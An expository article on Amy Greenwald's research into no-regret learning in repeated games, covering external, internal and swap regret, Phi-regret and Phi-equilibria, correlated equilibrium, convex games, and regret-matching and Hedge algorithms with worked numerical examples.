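# Amy Greenwald on No-Regret Learning, Phi-Regret and Equilibrium in Games

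## Repeated games, regret and correlated equilibrium

In a repeated game, the same players play round after round and can learn from earlier rounds. Amy Greenwald, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked where play ends up when every player in such a game uses a no-regret algorithm. This kind of learning rule guarantees that, over a long run of play, no simple change to the player's choices would have earned more on average, whatever the other players do. In *On No-Regret Learning, Fictitious Play, and Nash Equilibrium* (2001), Jafari, Greenwald and colleagues asked in particular whether Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, describes the outcome.

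Two years later, Greenwald and Jafari gave a general answer in *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*. Correlated equilibrium, which is looser than Nash equilibrium, is the tightest concept to which such play provably converges. The paper won an IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award in 2026. In Brown CS's *Amy Greenwald Receives An IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award* (2026), Greenwald remarks that it has only about 100 citations, although most modern papers on no-regret learning use its framework and notation.

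### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a reward function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time and may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions. In a zero-sum game the players' rewards add up to zero in every outcome, as in rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

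In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, and no player can raise their expected reward by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one.

Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues (2004) use the game of Chicken as an example in *Game-Theoretic Learning*, the slides of a lecture at the University of Pennsylvania. In the usual story, two drivers approach the same crossing. T and L mean giving way, B and R mean driving on, and each cell lists the row player's reward first.

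| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| B | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two of the Nash equilibria involve no randomness: (B, L) and (T, R). In each, one driver gives way and receives 2, while the other drives on and receives 7. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the column player chooses L with probability p, the row player expects 6p + 2(1 − p) from T and 7p from B. These payoffs are equal at p = 2/3, and by symmetry the row player must also choose T with probability 2/3. Each player then expects 14/3, or about 4.67, and the drivers collide one time in nine.

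Chicken also illustrates an old complaint about Nash equilibrium, which Foster and Vohra take from the game theorist Robert Aumann in their 1997 paper *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*. Why should a player assume that the other will play their part of a given equilibrium, especially when there are several? Chicken has two equilibria without randomness. Each driver prefers a different one, and nothing in the description of the game gives them a reason to expect one over the other.

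### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann proposed a different concept in 1974. Imagine a referee who draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution that all the players know, and who then tells each player, privately, only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing the recommendation, provided the others obey. Write q for the distribution, rᵢ for player i's reward and a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else. For every player i and every pair of actions j and k, the condition is

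Σ q(j, a₋ᵢ) · [rᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

with the sum running over all a₋ᵢ. The left-hand side is the expected gain from playing k every time the referee recommends j.

For Chicken, Greenwald and her co-authors put probability 1/2 on (T, L), 1/4 on (T, R), 1/4 on (B, L) and 0 on the collision, (B, R). A row player told to play B knows that the column player was told to play L, so obeying earns 7 and switching to T earns 6. A row player told to play T knows only that the column player was told L with probability 2/3 and R with probability 1/3. Obeying then earns an expected 6 · 2/3 + 2 · 1/3 = 14/3, and switching to B earns 7 · 2/3 + 0 · 1/3 = 14/3, so switching gains nothing. By symmetry, the same holds for the column player. Each player's expected reward is 6/2 + 2/4 + 7/4 = 5.25, against 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

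A player who hears T does equally well by obeying or driving on because of how the equilibrium was chosen. Greenwald and colleagues set the problem up as a linear program that maximises the sum of the two players' expected rewards, subject to the incentive conditions. Both players would like more probability on (T, L), where they get 6 each. But as that probability rises, a player who hears T can be surer that the other driver is giving way, and so has more reason to drive on. The optimum makes (T, L) as likely as it can be without making driving on better than obeying. The expected rewards then add up to 10.5, whereas no Nash equilibrium of the game yields more than 9.33 in total, so the players could not match this result by tossing a coin to decide which Nash equilibrium to play.

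Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the referee draws the actions independently, so correlated equilibria always exist. They are also easier to handle, because a finite list of linear inequalities defines them and they therefore form a convex polytope, while Nash equilibria are the fixed points of a more complicated map. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000) gives this difference as one reason not to expect simple learning procedures to find Nash equilibria in every game.

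### The coarse version

In 1978 Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial described a weaker concept, coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player can expect to gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation instead of agreeing to follow it. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. *No-Regret Learning and Game-Theoretic Equilibria* (Marks, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Greenwald supervised, gives a small example showing that the converse fails even in zero-sum games. The entries are the row player's rewards, and the column player receives the negative of each.

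| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the referee chooses (T, L) half the time and (B, M) the other half, both players get 0. The row player would also get 0 by committing to T or B, since the column player never plays R. If the column player commits to R, they win 1 when the row player plays T and lose 2 when the row player plays B, an average loss of 1/2. Neither player gains by committing to a fixed action, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

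If the column player hears the recommendation L before choosing, they can infer that the row player has T. Playing R would then win them 1, while playing L would win nothing. The distribution is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, even though R is a bad action on average, because the column player gains by switching to R whenever L is recommended.

How much this matters depends on whether players can bind themselves in advance. In their tutorial notes, *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang (2026) point out that coarse correlated equilibrium is hard to justify without a binding mechanism, because a player who has heard the recommendation can still deviate. They add that players in a coarse correlated equilibrium can even play strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

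### Three measures of regret

A repeated game doesn't need a referee. In each round, every player picks a mixed strategy based on the history so far, draws an action from it and collects a reward. Marks assumes that each player then learns what each of their own actions would have earned against the actions the others took in that round. Here aₜ is the action the player took in round t, and uₜ(a) is the reward that action a would have earned in that round. All three measures below compare actual play with altered play over T rounds. They hold the other players' actions fixed, so they don't account for how those players might have reacted to the altered play.

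External regret is the most the player could have gained by playing one fixed action throughout:

max over a of Σₜ [uₜ(a) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Internal regret is the most the player could have gained by playing some action b in every round in which they in fact played a, and leaving all other rounds alone:

max over a and b of Σ [uₜ(b) − uₜ(a)], summed over the rounds with aₜ = a.

Swap regret allows a separate replacement for every action at once. If φ is any rule that assigns to each action an action to play in its place, swap regret is

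max over φ of Σₜ [uₜ(φ(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Marks traces external regret to a 1957 paper by James Hannan and internal regret to Foster and Vohra. The name "swap regret" comes from Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour. A player with n actions has n fixed actions to consider for external regret, n(n − 1) single replacements for internal regret and nⁿ rules for swap regret. With ten actions, the counts are 10, 90 and ten billion. Swap regret is never smaller than the other two because "always play a" and "play b instead of a" are both among the rules for swap regret.

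It can be far larger than external regret. The following example is modelled on one in Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang's *Introduction*. A learner with three actions plays them in turn, and the pattern repeats every three rounds.

| Round | Action played | Reward of action 1 | Reward of action 2 | Reward of action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

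The learner earns 1 in every third round, for a total of T/3. Playing any one of the three actions throughout would also have earned T/3, so external regret is zero however long play continues. But the learner plays action 1 exactly when action 2 would earn 1, and action 2 exactly when action 1 would, and external regret does not detect these mistakes. Swapping the two actions would have earned 1 in every round, so swap regret is 2T/3. Internal regret is T/3, because a single replacement corrects only one of the two mistakes.

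### What was known before 2003

By the end of the 1990s, researchers had linked two of these measures to two kinds of equilibrium. The link for external regret concerns two-player zero-sum games. In a game with value v, the row player has a strategy that guarantees an expected reward of at least v, and the column player has one that limits that reward to at most v. These are called minimax strategies. If both players use algorithms without external regret, the row player's average reward approaches v, and the frequencies of each player's actions approach the set of that player's minimax strategies.

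Hannan proved in 1957 that a player can drive average external regret to zero or below, whatever the other players do. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, gave a simple algorithm with an explicit bound. Unlike Hannan's procedure, it does not require the player to know the game in advance. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average loss of a player with n actions over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight by at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.015. A minimax strategy would have lost no more per round than the value of the game, so the learner's average loss exceeds the value by at most the same bound. Freund and Schapire also used the bound to give a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which states that the value exists.

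Marks gives a short argument for two such learners. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the row player cannot gain by committing to a fixed action, so they earn at least as much as their best reply to the column player's frequencies would, which is at least v. By the same reasoning, the column player concedes at most v. The row player's reward is therefore exactly v, and no fixed action would earn more against the column player's frequencies, so those frequencies form a minimax strategy. In the two-by-three game above, for example, the value is 0 and both players get 0, although the equilibrium is only a coarse one. In zero-sum games, then, neither player's average reward is lower under the weaker concept, but the argument does not carry over to games like Chicken, where the players' interests partly coincide.

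For games in general, the known result linked internal regret to correlated equilibrium. The empirical distribution of play is the share of past rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. A player's average gain per round from having played k whenever they played j equals the left-hand side of Aumann's condition, with the empirical distribution in place of the referee's. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that every player's average internal regret vanishes if and only if the empirical distribution approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The correlation comes from the common history, which all the players observe and respond to. If the players in Marks's game alternated between (T, L) and (B, M) forever, neither would have any external regret, but the column player would have an average internal regret of 1/2 for playing L instead of R.

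It remained to show that players can eliminate internal regret. Foster and Vohra reached correlated equilibrium through forecasting. In their model, each player forecasts the other's next action and plays a best response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated: over all the rounds in which a player gave some action a probability of 30 per cent, the other player must have taken it about 30 per cent of the time. In every round in which a player chose x, x was a best response to the forecast, so it is also a best response to the average of those forecasts. By calibration, this average matches what the opponent did in those rounds. The player therefore had no reason to replace x with another action, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. Foster and Vohra also proved that a player can produce calibrated forecasts against any opponent, as long as the forecasts are randomised.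 Hart and Mas-Colell later obtained the same convergence without forecasts, using regret matching, in which players shift towards the actions they regret not having taken.

None of this leads to Nash equilibrium in general. Foster and Vohra showed that, for almost every game, each correlated equilibrium is the limit of play under some choice of calibrated forecasts, so calibration alone cannot single out the Nash equilibria among them. That left open whether guarding against a different or larger set of deviations would lead to a narrower set of outcomes. According to Marks, one original goal of the research with Greenwald was to find an equilibrium concept more powerful than those already known.

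## Phi-regret and Phi-equilibrium

External, internal and swap regret differ only in which changes to past play they consider. Greenwald and Jafari made this set of changes a variable, Φ, and defined a corresponding regret and equilibrium for each Φ. If no-regret learning could lead to an equilibrium concept tighter than correlated equilibrium, some choice of Φ should produce it.

### Definitions

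A deviation is a function φ from a player's actions to that same set of actions. It puts φ(a) in place of a every time the player takes a. In the notation of the three earlier measures, the player's Φ-regret after T rounds is

max over φ in Φ of Σₜ [uₜ(φ(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

A learning algorithm has no Φ-regret if, whatever the other players do, the average regret per round for each φ in Φ converges to zero or below with probability 1.

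For the matching equilibrium, give each player i a set Φᵢ. A joint distribution q is a Φ-equilibrium if, for every player i and every φ in Φᵢ,

Σ q(a) · [rᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(a)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions a. If a referee draws a from q and tells each player their own part, the left-hand side is what player i expects to gain by running every recommendation through φ while the others obey.

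Particular choices of Φ give the familiar concepts. If Φ contains only the constant deviations, which send every action to the same action k, the regret is external regret. The inequality then compares obeying the referee with committing to k before hearing the recommendation, so the Φ-equilibria are the coarse correlated equilibria. If each deviation instead replaces one action j with another action k and leaves the rest unchanged, the regret is internal regret. The bracket is zero whenever the referee recommends an action other than j, so the inequality reduces to Aumann's condition and the Φ-equilibria are the correlated equilibria.

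A larger Φ can only raise the regret and shrink the set of equilibria. In a finite game the set is never empty, because a Nash equilibrium satisfies the inequality for every possible deviation. The players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, so a player learns nothing from a recommendation about what the others will do. Marks also points out that the set is always convex, since each condition is linear in q and any average of two Φ-equilibria is therefore another one.

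### Why play approaches the equilibria

Let z be the empirical distribution of play after T rounds. Putting z in place of q gives

Σ z(a) · [rᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(a)] = (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(φ(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Both sides add up the same gains, but the right-hand side takes the rounds in order and the left-hand side groups them by outcome. Suppose that in ten rounds of Chicken the players reach (T, L) six times, (T, R) twice and (B, L) twice. If the row player had driven on instead of giving way, it would have gained 1 in each (T, L) round and lost 2 in each (T, R) round, a net gain of 2, or 0.2 per round. A referee who recommended the outcomes with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would give the row player the same incentive to disobey, 0.6 · 1 − 0.2 · 2 = 0.2.

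The convergence theorem extends Hart and Mas-Colell's result for internal regret to other kinds of regret. For finite sets Φᵢ, the empirical distribution z approaches the set of Φ-equilibria if and only if every player's average Φ-regret falls to zero or below in the limit. The left-hand side of each equilibrium inequality changes continuously with the distribution, so if z approaches the set, the average regrets must approach values of at most zero. For the converse, suppose the regrets fall as required but z keeps returning to points at least some fixed distance from the set. The joint distributions over finitely many outcomes form a closed and bounded set, so some sequence of those points converges to a limit outside the set of Φ-equilibria. By continuity, this limit satisfies every inequality and is therefore a Φ-equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

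The identity also gives a finite-time bound, which *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) uses. After T rounds, no player could gain more than the largest average Φ-regret by applying a deviation in Φ to the average of play so far. These results hold however the players reason, and the only difficulty is keeping regret low.

The theorem guarantees that the empirical distribution of play converges to a set of equilibria, but not necessarily to a single point in that set. Suppose two drivers play (B, L) for 10 rounds, (T, R) for the next 100, (B, L) for the next 1,000 and so on. Each round is a Nash equilibrium, so neither driver ever has any regret. But the share of (B, L) swings between about 9 and 91 per cent forever, so the empirical distribution never converges, even though it always stays inside the set of correlated equilibria. Even when the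 distribution does converge, the theorem does not determine which equilibrium it reaches, and in Chicken a player can average 2 or 7 depending on the equilibrium.

### Opponents who adapt

The theorem requires each player's guarantee to hold against opponents who are also learning and whose next moves depend on what the player has done so far. According to Marks, the 2003 definition was weaker because it covered only sequences of opposing actions fixed before the first round.

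Marks illustrates the gap with rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The player's goal is to average at least 0, the value of the game. The player chooses each action with probability 1/3 in odd rounds and repeats the previous action in even rounds. This achieves the goal against a fixed sequence of actions, because the player is equally likely to play rock, paper or scissors in any given round. But an opponent who observes the player's actions can win every even round by playing whatever beats the player's previous action, such as paper after rock. If that opponent plays at random in odd rounds, the player loses half a point per round on average.

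An algorithm that has no external regret against fixed sequences can have the same flaw. If such an algorithm draws one action for each pair of rounds and plays it twice, it still has no regret against a fixed sequence, because each pair amounts to a single round with higher stakes. Against the watcher it averages −1/2, while some fixed action would have earned at least 0, as one always does against any mix of rock, paper and scissors. Its average external regret is therefore at least 1/2.

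Marks closes the gap by requiring the guarantee to hold against all opposing learning algorithms, which can respond to the whole history. The measure of regret stays the same.

### Internal regret is already the strongest kind

In a finite game, protection against every possible deviation leads to the same equilibria as protection against single replacements alone, even though single replacements are only a tiny fraction of all deviations.

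Take any deviation φ and a player's record of past play. In the rounds where the player took action j, φ does exactly what the single replacement of j by φ(j) does, and that replacement changes nothing in any other round. The regret for φ is therefore a sum with one term for each action:

regret for φ = Σⱼ (regret for replacing j with φ(j)).

If no single replacement would have gained anything, every term is zero or negative, and so is the sum. In the earlier example of the learner cycling through three actions, the swap regret of 2T/3 is the sum of the gains from two single replacements, T/3 each.

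The same calculation, with a joint distribution in place of the record, shows that no deviation raises a player's expected payoff in a correlated equilibrium. Every Φ is a set of such deviations, so no Φ in Greenwald and Jafari's framework can give a stronger equilibrium concept. They introduced this result with the words "perhaps surprisingly".

The equivalence between no internal regret and no swap regret holds in the limit. With n actions, swap regret can be up to n times internal regret, which matters when the goal is to bring regret below a fixed tolerance. Suppose a learner plays each of 1,000 actions equally often, and each action has a fixed alternative that would have earned 1 more whenever the learner played that action. Replacing one action changes only one round in a thousand, so average internal regret is 0.001, while average swap regret is 1. *Fast swap regret minimization and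 applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) distinguishes the two notions for this reason, where the goal is regret below a constant fraction of the number of rounds.

The ceiling also applies only to deviations that depend solely on the action played. Marks notes that Ehud Lehrer's framework, also published in 2003, includes Greenwald's as a special case and lets the replacement action depend on the history of play as well.

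### What follows for Nash equilibrium

In 2003, Greenwald and Jafari concluded that Nash equilibrium is "not a necessary outcome" of no-Φ-regret learning. In 2004 lecture slides, Greenwald and colleagues made the stronger claim that Nash equilibrium "cannot be learned" this way, but the proof supports the 2003 wording.

Every Nash equilibrium is a Φ-equilibrium for every Φ, so the theorem does not rule out convergence to a Nash equilibrium. In some games it implies it. The slides open with a prisoners' dilemma in which each player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. A player's regret for not having always defected is therefore the number of rounds in which they cooperated. If this regret vanishes on average for both players, both defect in almost every round, so play approaches mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

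No-regret learning cannot guarantee a Nash equilibrium in every game. Suppose two players of Chicken follow a script that repeats (T, L), (T, L), (T, R), (B, L), and each switches to an algorithm without internal regret as soon as the other departs from the script. Over a full cycle, neither player could gain by replacing one action with another wherever they played it, and each loses at most a fixed amount if the other departs. Each player's rule therefore has no internal regret against any opponent. When both players use these rules, play converges to the correlated equilibrium worth 5.25 to each player, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

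No choice of Φ can pick out exactly the Nash equilibria of Chicken, either. Both (B, L) and (T, R) are Nash equilibria, but an even mixture of them is not, because the players' actions are no longer independent. The set of Φ-equilibria is convex, so if it contains both outcomes, it must also contain the mixture. If "learned" means "guaranteed in every game", the 2004 slides are also right, but that is a narrower statement than the one on the page.

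### An objection, and games with continuous choices

The framework allows a vast number of regret measures, but the strongest of them leads to correlated equilibrium, which Aumann had described in 1974 and which earlier researchers had already shown how to reach. Marks acknowledges that the value of the general framework is therefore "called into question", and says its worth becomes evident only in convex games and extensive-form games. In *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games* (2008), Gordon, Greenwald and Marks likewise accept that external and internal regret are the only kinds of known interest in finite games, and they base their case for the framework on games with richer sets of choices.

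In a convex game, each player picks a point, such as a division of a budget or a plan for routing traffic, from a closed, bounded and convex set A, and rewards are linear in each player's choice. Stoltz and Lugosi had already shown in *Learning correlated equilibria in games with compact sets of strategies* (2005) that suitable regret-minimising play converges to correlated equilibria in such games.

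Internal regret, the strongest kind in finite games, is not useful when players choose from a continuum of actions. Suppose a player chooses a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random and receives that number as a reward. The player earns 1/2 on average but could have earned 1 by always choosing 1. Replacing one particular number with another gains nothing on average, because each number is chosen with probability zero. The player therefore has external regret but no internal regret, which is impossible in a finite game. In Marks's version of the argument, any profile in which all players spread their choices smoothly has no internal regret, whatever the rewards.

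Marks repairs it by letting a deviation send every action in a set S to a single action and leave actions outside S unchanged. Any deviation is a limit of deviations that take finitely many values, and each of those breaks up into finitely many pieces of this form. If no such piece gains, no deviation does, so the argument for finite games still works. But there are infinitely many sets S to guard against, and a learner cannot keep a separate tally for each.

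Gordon and colleagues looked instead at what lies between external and swap regret. They distinguish five kinds of regret, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

- External regret, where the deviations are the constant maps.
- Extensive-form regret, for games played as a tree of successive moves. A deviation names certain moves and, for each, an alternative plan. Whenever the player is about to make a named move, they follow the alternative from that point on.
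- Linear regret, where the deviations are all the linear maps from A into itself.
- Finite-element regret, for sets A with flat sides and finitely many corners. Divide A into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, using only its corners. A deviation sends each corner to any point of A, and every other point moves in proportion to the corners of its own triangle.
- Swap regret, where the deviations are all maps from A into itself, apart from pathological ones for which expected rewards would make no sense.

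An algorithm with no swap regret also has no finite-element regret, and therefore no linear regret, and so on down to external regret. (Constant maps count as linear only if a player's choice has a coordinate that always equals 1, or something equivalent. Mixed strategies qualify because their probabilities add up to 1.) External regret still corresponds to coarse correlated equilibrium and swap regret to correlated equilibrium. Extensive-form regret corresponds to extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which the referee reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the point where it applies.

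A change of plan in a game tree can also be written as a linear map, though this is less obvious. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which a player first chooses between a₁, which ends the game, and a₂, after which they choose a₃ or a₄. They describe a strategy by four weights, one per move. Each weight is the probability of that move multiplied by the probabilities of the player's own earlier choices leading to it. Ending the game is (1, 0, 0, 0), and continuing with a₃ is (0, 1, 1, 0). The deviation "play a₂ and then a₃ instead of a₁" turns the first vector into the second and leaves the second unchanged. A single four-by-four matrix applies this deviation to every strategy.

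In a longer version of the paper, Gordon and colleagues prove that all five kinds are distinct. A small example separates finite-element from linear regret. A player picks a point (x, y) in the unit square, and the following four rounds repeat.

| Round | Point played | Reward for playing (x, y) | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | x | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −x | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | x | 1 |
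| 4 | (0, 1) | −x | 0 |

The player earns 0 in total. The two corners from rounds 1 and 3 have the same midpoint as the two from rounds 2 and 4, and a linear map preserves midpoints. The rewards therefore still cancel after any linear deviation, so linear regret is zero. A finite-element deviation can move each corner separately. Swapping (0, 0) and (1, 0) would earn the player 2 every four rounds, so finite-element regret is at least T/2.

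Swap regret is stronger still because swap deviations can also move interior points independently of the corners. Suppose a player on the interval from 0 to 1 plays 0, 1/2 and 1 in turn, with reward functions x, −2x and x, for a total reward of 0. A finite-element deviation must send 1/2 to the midpoint between the points where it sends 0 and 1, so the total stays at 0. A swap deviation can send 0 to 1 and 1/2 to 0 while leaving 1 in place, which earns 2 every three rounds.

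Correlated equilibrium is still the tightest guarantee, and the objection stands to that extent. Rewards are linear, so a point inside A earns the same as a lottery over corners that averages to that point. When A has finitely many corners, a player can therefore treat them as the actions of a finite game. On the corners, finite-element deviations include every possible reassignment. Gordon and colleagues show that players who randomise over corners in the right way, with no finite-element regret, converge to the correlated equilibria of the original convex game.

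The framework is useful when that guarantee takes a lot of computation. A cube in 20 dimensions has over a million corners, and so more than a trillion ways to replace one corner with another, whereas a linear map of the cube is a matrix of about 400 numbers. The intermediate kinds of regret offer more than coarse correlated equilibrium without requiring a player to consider every corner, and later researchers have pursued this approach. According to *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), Farina and Pipis established efficient learning dynamics for linear swap regret in 2023. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) lists further variants of Φ-regret for extensive-form games and for Bayesian games, in which players hold private information.

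## Algorithms that achieve no Phi-regret

The convergence theorem is useful only if a player can keep Φ-regret low against any opponents. Greenwald and Jafari gave a rule that does this for every finite Φ. They called it regret matching, after the work of Hart and Mas-Colell.

### Regret matching

After each round, the player learns what every action would have earned. Greenwald and colleagues then have the player take four steps:

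1. For each deviation φ in Φ, add up the regret so far, X(φ), which is the total the player would have gained by applying φ in every past round.
2. Turn each total into a non-negative weight Y(φ) with a fixed formula, the link function. The quadratic rule uses Y(φ) = max(X(φ), 0), so a deviation that would have lost reward gets no weight.
3. Average the deviations by weight: M = Σ Y(φ)·φ / Σ Y(φ).
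4. Play a mixed strategy q that the average leaves unchanged, so that M(q) = q.

If all the weights are zero, the player has no regret and may play anything.

A deviation moves probability between actions in a mixed strategy. For example, "play b instead of a" moves all of a's probability to b. The average M is therefore a matrix of transition probabilities between actions, and q is a stationary distribution of the corresponding Markov chain. Such a distribution always exists, and the player can find it by solving a system of linear equations.

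For example, a player with three actions might have a regret of 2 for not having played action 2 instead of action 1, a regret of 1 for action 3 instead of action 2, a regret of 1 for action 1 instead of action 3, and no other positive regret. These regrets add up to 4, so M moves half of action 1's probability to action 2, a quarter of action 2's to action 3, and a quarter of action 3's to action 1. At a fixed point q, each action must gain as much probability as it loses, so q₁/2 = q₂/4 = q₃/4, which gives q = (1/5, 2/5, 2/5). The player still uses action 1, which has the largest regret, but half as often as each of the others.

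Now let the next round's rewards be any numbers r₁, r₂ and r₃. The expected regrets for the three replacements, multiplied by their weights, are

2 · 1/5 · (r₂ − r₁) + 1 · 2/5 · (r₃ − r₂) + 1 · 2/5 · (r₁ − r₃) = 0.

For example, if action 2 earns 1 and the other actions earn 0, the expected regret for 1→2 rises by 1/5 and the expected regret for 2→3 falls by 2/5. The first regret has twice the weight of the second, so the weighted changes cancel.

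The same cancellation occurs for every Φ and every link function. Write r·q for the expected reward of q. Then

Σ Y(φ) · [r·φ(q) − r·q] = (Σ Y(φ)) · [r·M(q) − r·q] = 0.

The first equality follows from the definition of M, and the second from M(q) = q. The argument holds for any r, so even an opponent who knows q and picks the worst possible rewards cannot make the weighted sum positive.

### From cancellation to no regret

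Individual regrets can still grow when their weighted sum is zero, so the no-regret guarantee relies on a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1956 for games whose payoffs are vectors. The regret vector has one coordinate for each deviation, and the player wants its average to approach the region where no coordinate is positive. By Blackwell's theorem, this happens if, in every round, the expected new regrets, weighted by the positive parts of the old ones, add up to zero or less. The quadratic rule uses those positive parts as its weights, so this sum is zero and the condition holds.

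A short calculation shows why this works and how fast. Let S be the sum of the squares of all positive regrets. A further round with new regrets ρ(φ) raises S by at most

2 Σ Y(φ)ρ(φ) + Σ ρ(φ)².

The first term is zero in expectation. For internal regret with rewards between 0 and 1, only |A| − 1 deviations change the action just played, where |A| is the number of actions, so the second term is at most |A| − 1. After T rounds, S is at most (|A| − 1)T in expectation. No single regret exceeds the square root of S, so the largest average regret is at most √((|A| − 1)/T) in expectation. Marks derives a family of bounds that includes this one, and shows that the average regrets fall to zero or below with probability 1.

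### Hedge and the Hart–Mas-Colell rule

If Φ contains only the constant deviations, the player can skip the linear equations. "Always play a" turns every mixed strategy into a, so M(q) is the same whatever q is, and the fixed point simply plays each action a with probability proportional to its weight Y(a). With the quadratic link, this is Hart and Mas-Colell's rule for external regret: play each action in proportion to its positive regret. (Their main procedure for reaching correlated equilibrium starts from the last action played and does not compute a fixed point.)

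The exponential link sets Y(φ) = exp(ηX(φ)), where η > 0 controls how sharply the player reacts. The external regret for action a is the total reward a would have earned minus the player's actual total reward. The player's total is the same for every action, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. This gives Freund and Schapire's Hedge algorithm, which plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η · its total reward so far).

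With external regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the Hart–Mas-Colell rule plays the three actions with probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 per cent. Hedge with η = 0.5 plays them with probabilities of about 69, 25 and 6 per cent, and it always gives every action a positive probability.

Internal regret takes more computation to control than external regret. According to Marks, each round takes on the order of |A|³ steps for internal regret, mostly to compute the fixed point, and |A| steps for external regret. With 100 actions, that is about a million steps instead of a hundred.

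### How the bounds compare

For the exponential link, Marks bounds the expected average regret by

ln|Φ|/(ηT) + η/2.

The exponential bound depends on the number of deviations only through its logarithm, which helps when there are many actions. With 100 actions, there are 9,900 internal deviations. After 10,000 rounds, the quadratic rule's bound is √(99/10,000), or about 0.10. The exponential bound is smallest at η ≈ 0.043, where it is also about 0.043.

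Choosing η this way requires knowing T in advance. If η stays fixed, the bound never falls below η/2, about 0.021 here, and after roughly 200,000 rounds the quadratic rule has the better guarantee. A player can avoid this floor by periodically restarting with a smaller η.

Both bounds assume that the player sees what every action would have earned. Marks also built a version for players who see only their own reward. In each round, the player acts completely at random with a small probability λ. The player then estimates the chosen action's reward by dividing the reward received by the probability of choosing that action, and sets the estimates for all other actions to zero. These estimates are correct on average, apart from a common scale factor. Random play can reduce the player's reward by up to λ per round on average, so the player restarts the algorithm with ever smaller values of λ.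 Marks describes the result as the first no-regret algorithm of this kind for general Φ.

### The 2008 reduction

Regret matching stores one number per deviation, which is impossible when Φ is infinite, as it is for the linear deviations of a convex game. Gordon and colleagues removed this limit in 2008 by treating the deviations themselves as things to choose between. Their algorithm needs two components: a learner with no external regret whose "actions" are the members of Φ, and a method for finding fixed points. In each round t:

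1. The learner picks a deviation φₜ from Φ.
2. The player plays a point xₜ with φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ.
3. The player observes the reward function uₜ and tells the learner that each deviation φ would have earned uₜ(φ(xₜ)).

The proof takes three lines:

Φ-regret = max over φ of Σₜ uₜ(φ(xₜ)) − Σₜ uₜ(xₜ)
= max over φ of Σₜ uₜ(φ(xₜ)) − Σₜ uₜ(φₜ(xₜ))
= the learner's external regret over Φ.

The second line replaces xₜ with φₜ(xₜ), which equals xₜ. The third line holds because the learner chose φₜ, earned uₜ(φₜ(xₜ)), and could have earned uₜ(φ(xₜ)) with any fixed φ. The fixed points can be approximate. If the error in round t is at most 1/√t, the errors add at most a constant multiple of √T to the total regret, so their contribution to the average regret goes to zero.

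For a finite list of deviations, Hedge can serve as the learner. It chooses a weighted average of the deviations, and the player plays a fixed point of that average. This procedure is regret matching with the exponential link. Blum and Mansour's algorithm for swap regret is another instance, as *Introduction* explains. There, Φ is the set of all transition matrices. Each row or column of such a matrix is a separate probability distribution for one action, so the player can run one copy of Hedge per action. This keeps total swap regret within 2√(T|A| ln|A|), or about 0.43 per round with 100 actions and 10,000 rounds. Multiplying the internal-regret bound of 0.043 by the number of actions would give 4.3, which is useless when no reward exceeds 1.

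Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale had independently found a similar algorithm, but its running time grows with the number of corners of Φ. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a d-dimensional cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. A matrix maps this cube into itself if the absolute values of the entries in each row add up to at most 1. Each row then belongs to a diamond-shaped set with 2d corners, so the set of matrices has (2d)^d corners. For d = 20 that is more than 10³² corners, but each matrix has only 400 entries. The row condition is also easy to check, so a learner that works with the matrix directly needs time polynomial in d.

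The reduction requires that the learner can search Φ efficiently and that every deviation it picks has a fixed point the player can find. Both requirements are easy to meet for linear deviations on a set defined by a few linear constraints. Much of the later research deals with cases where one of them is hard to meet.

### Deviation types in game trees

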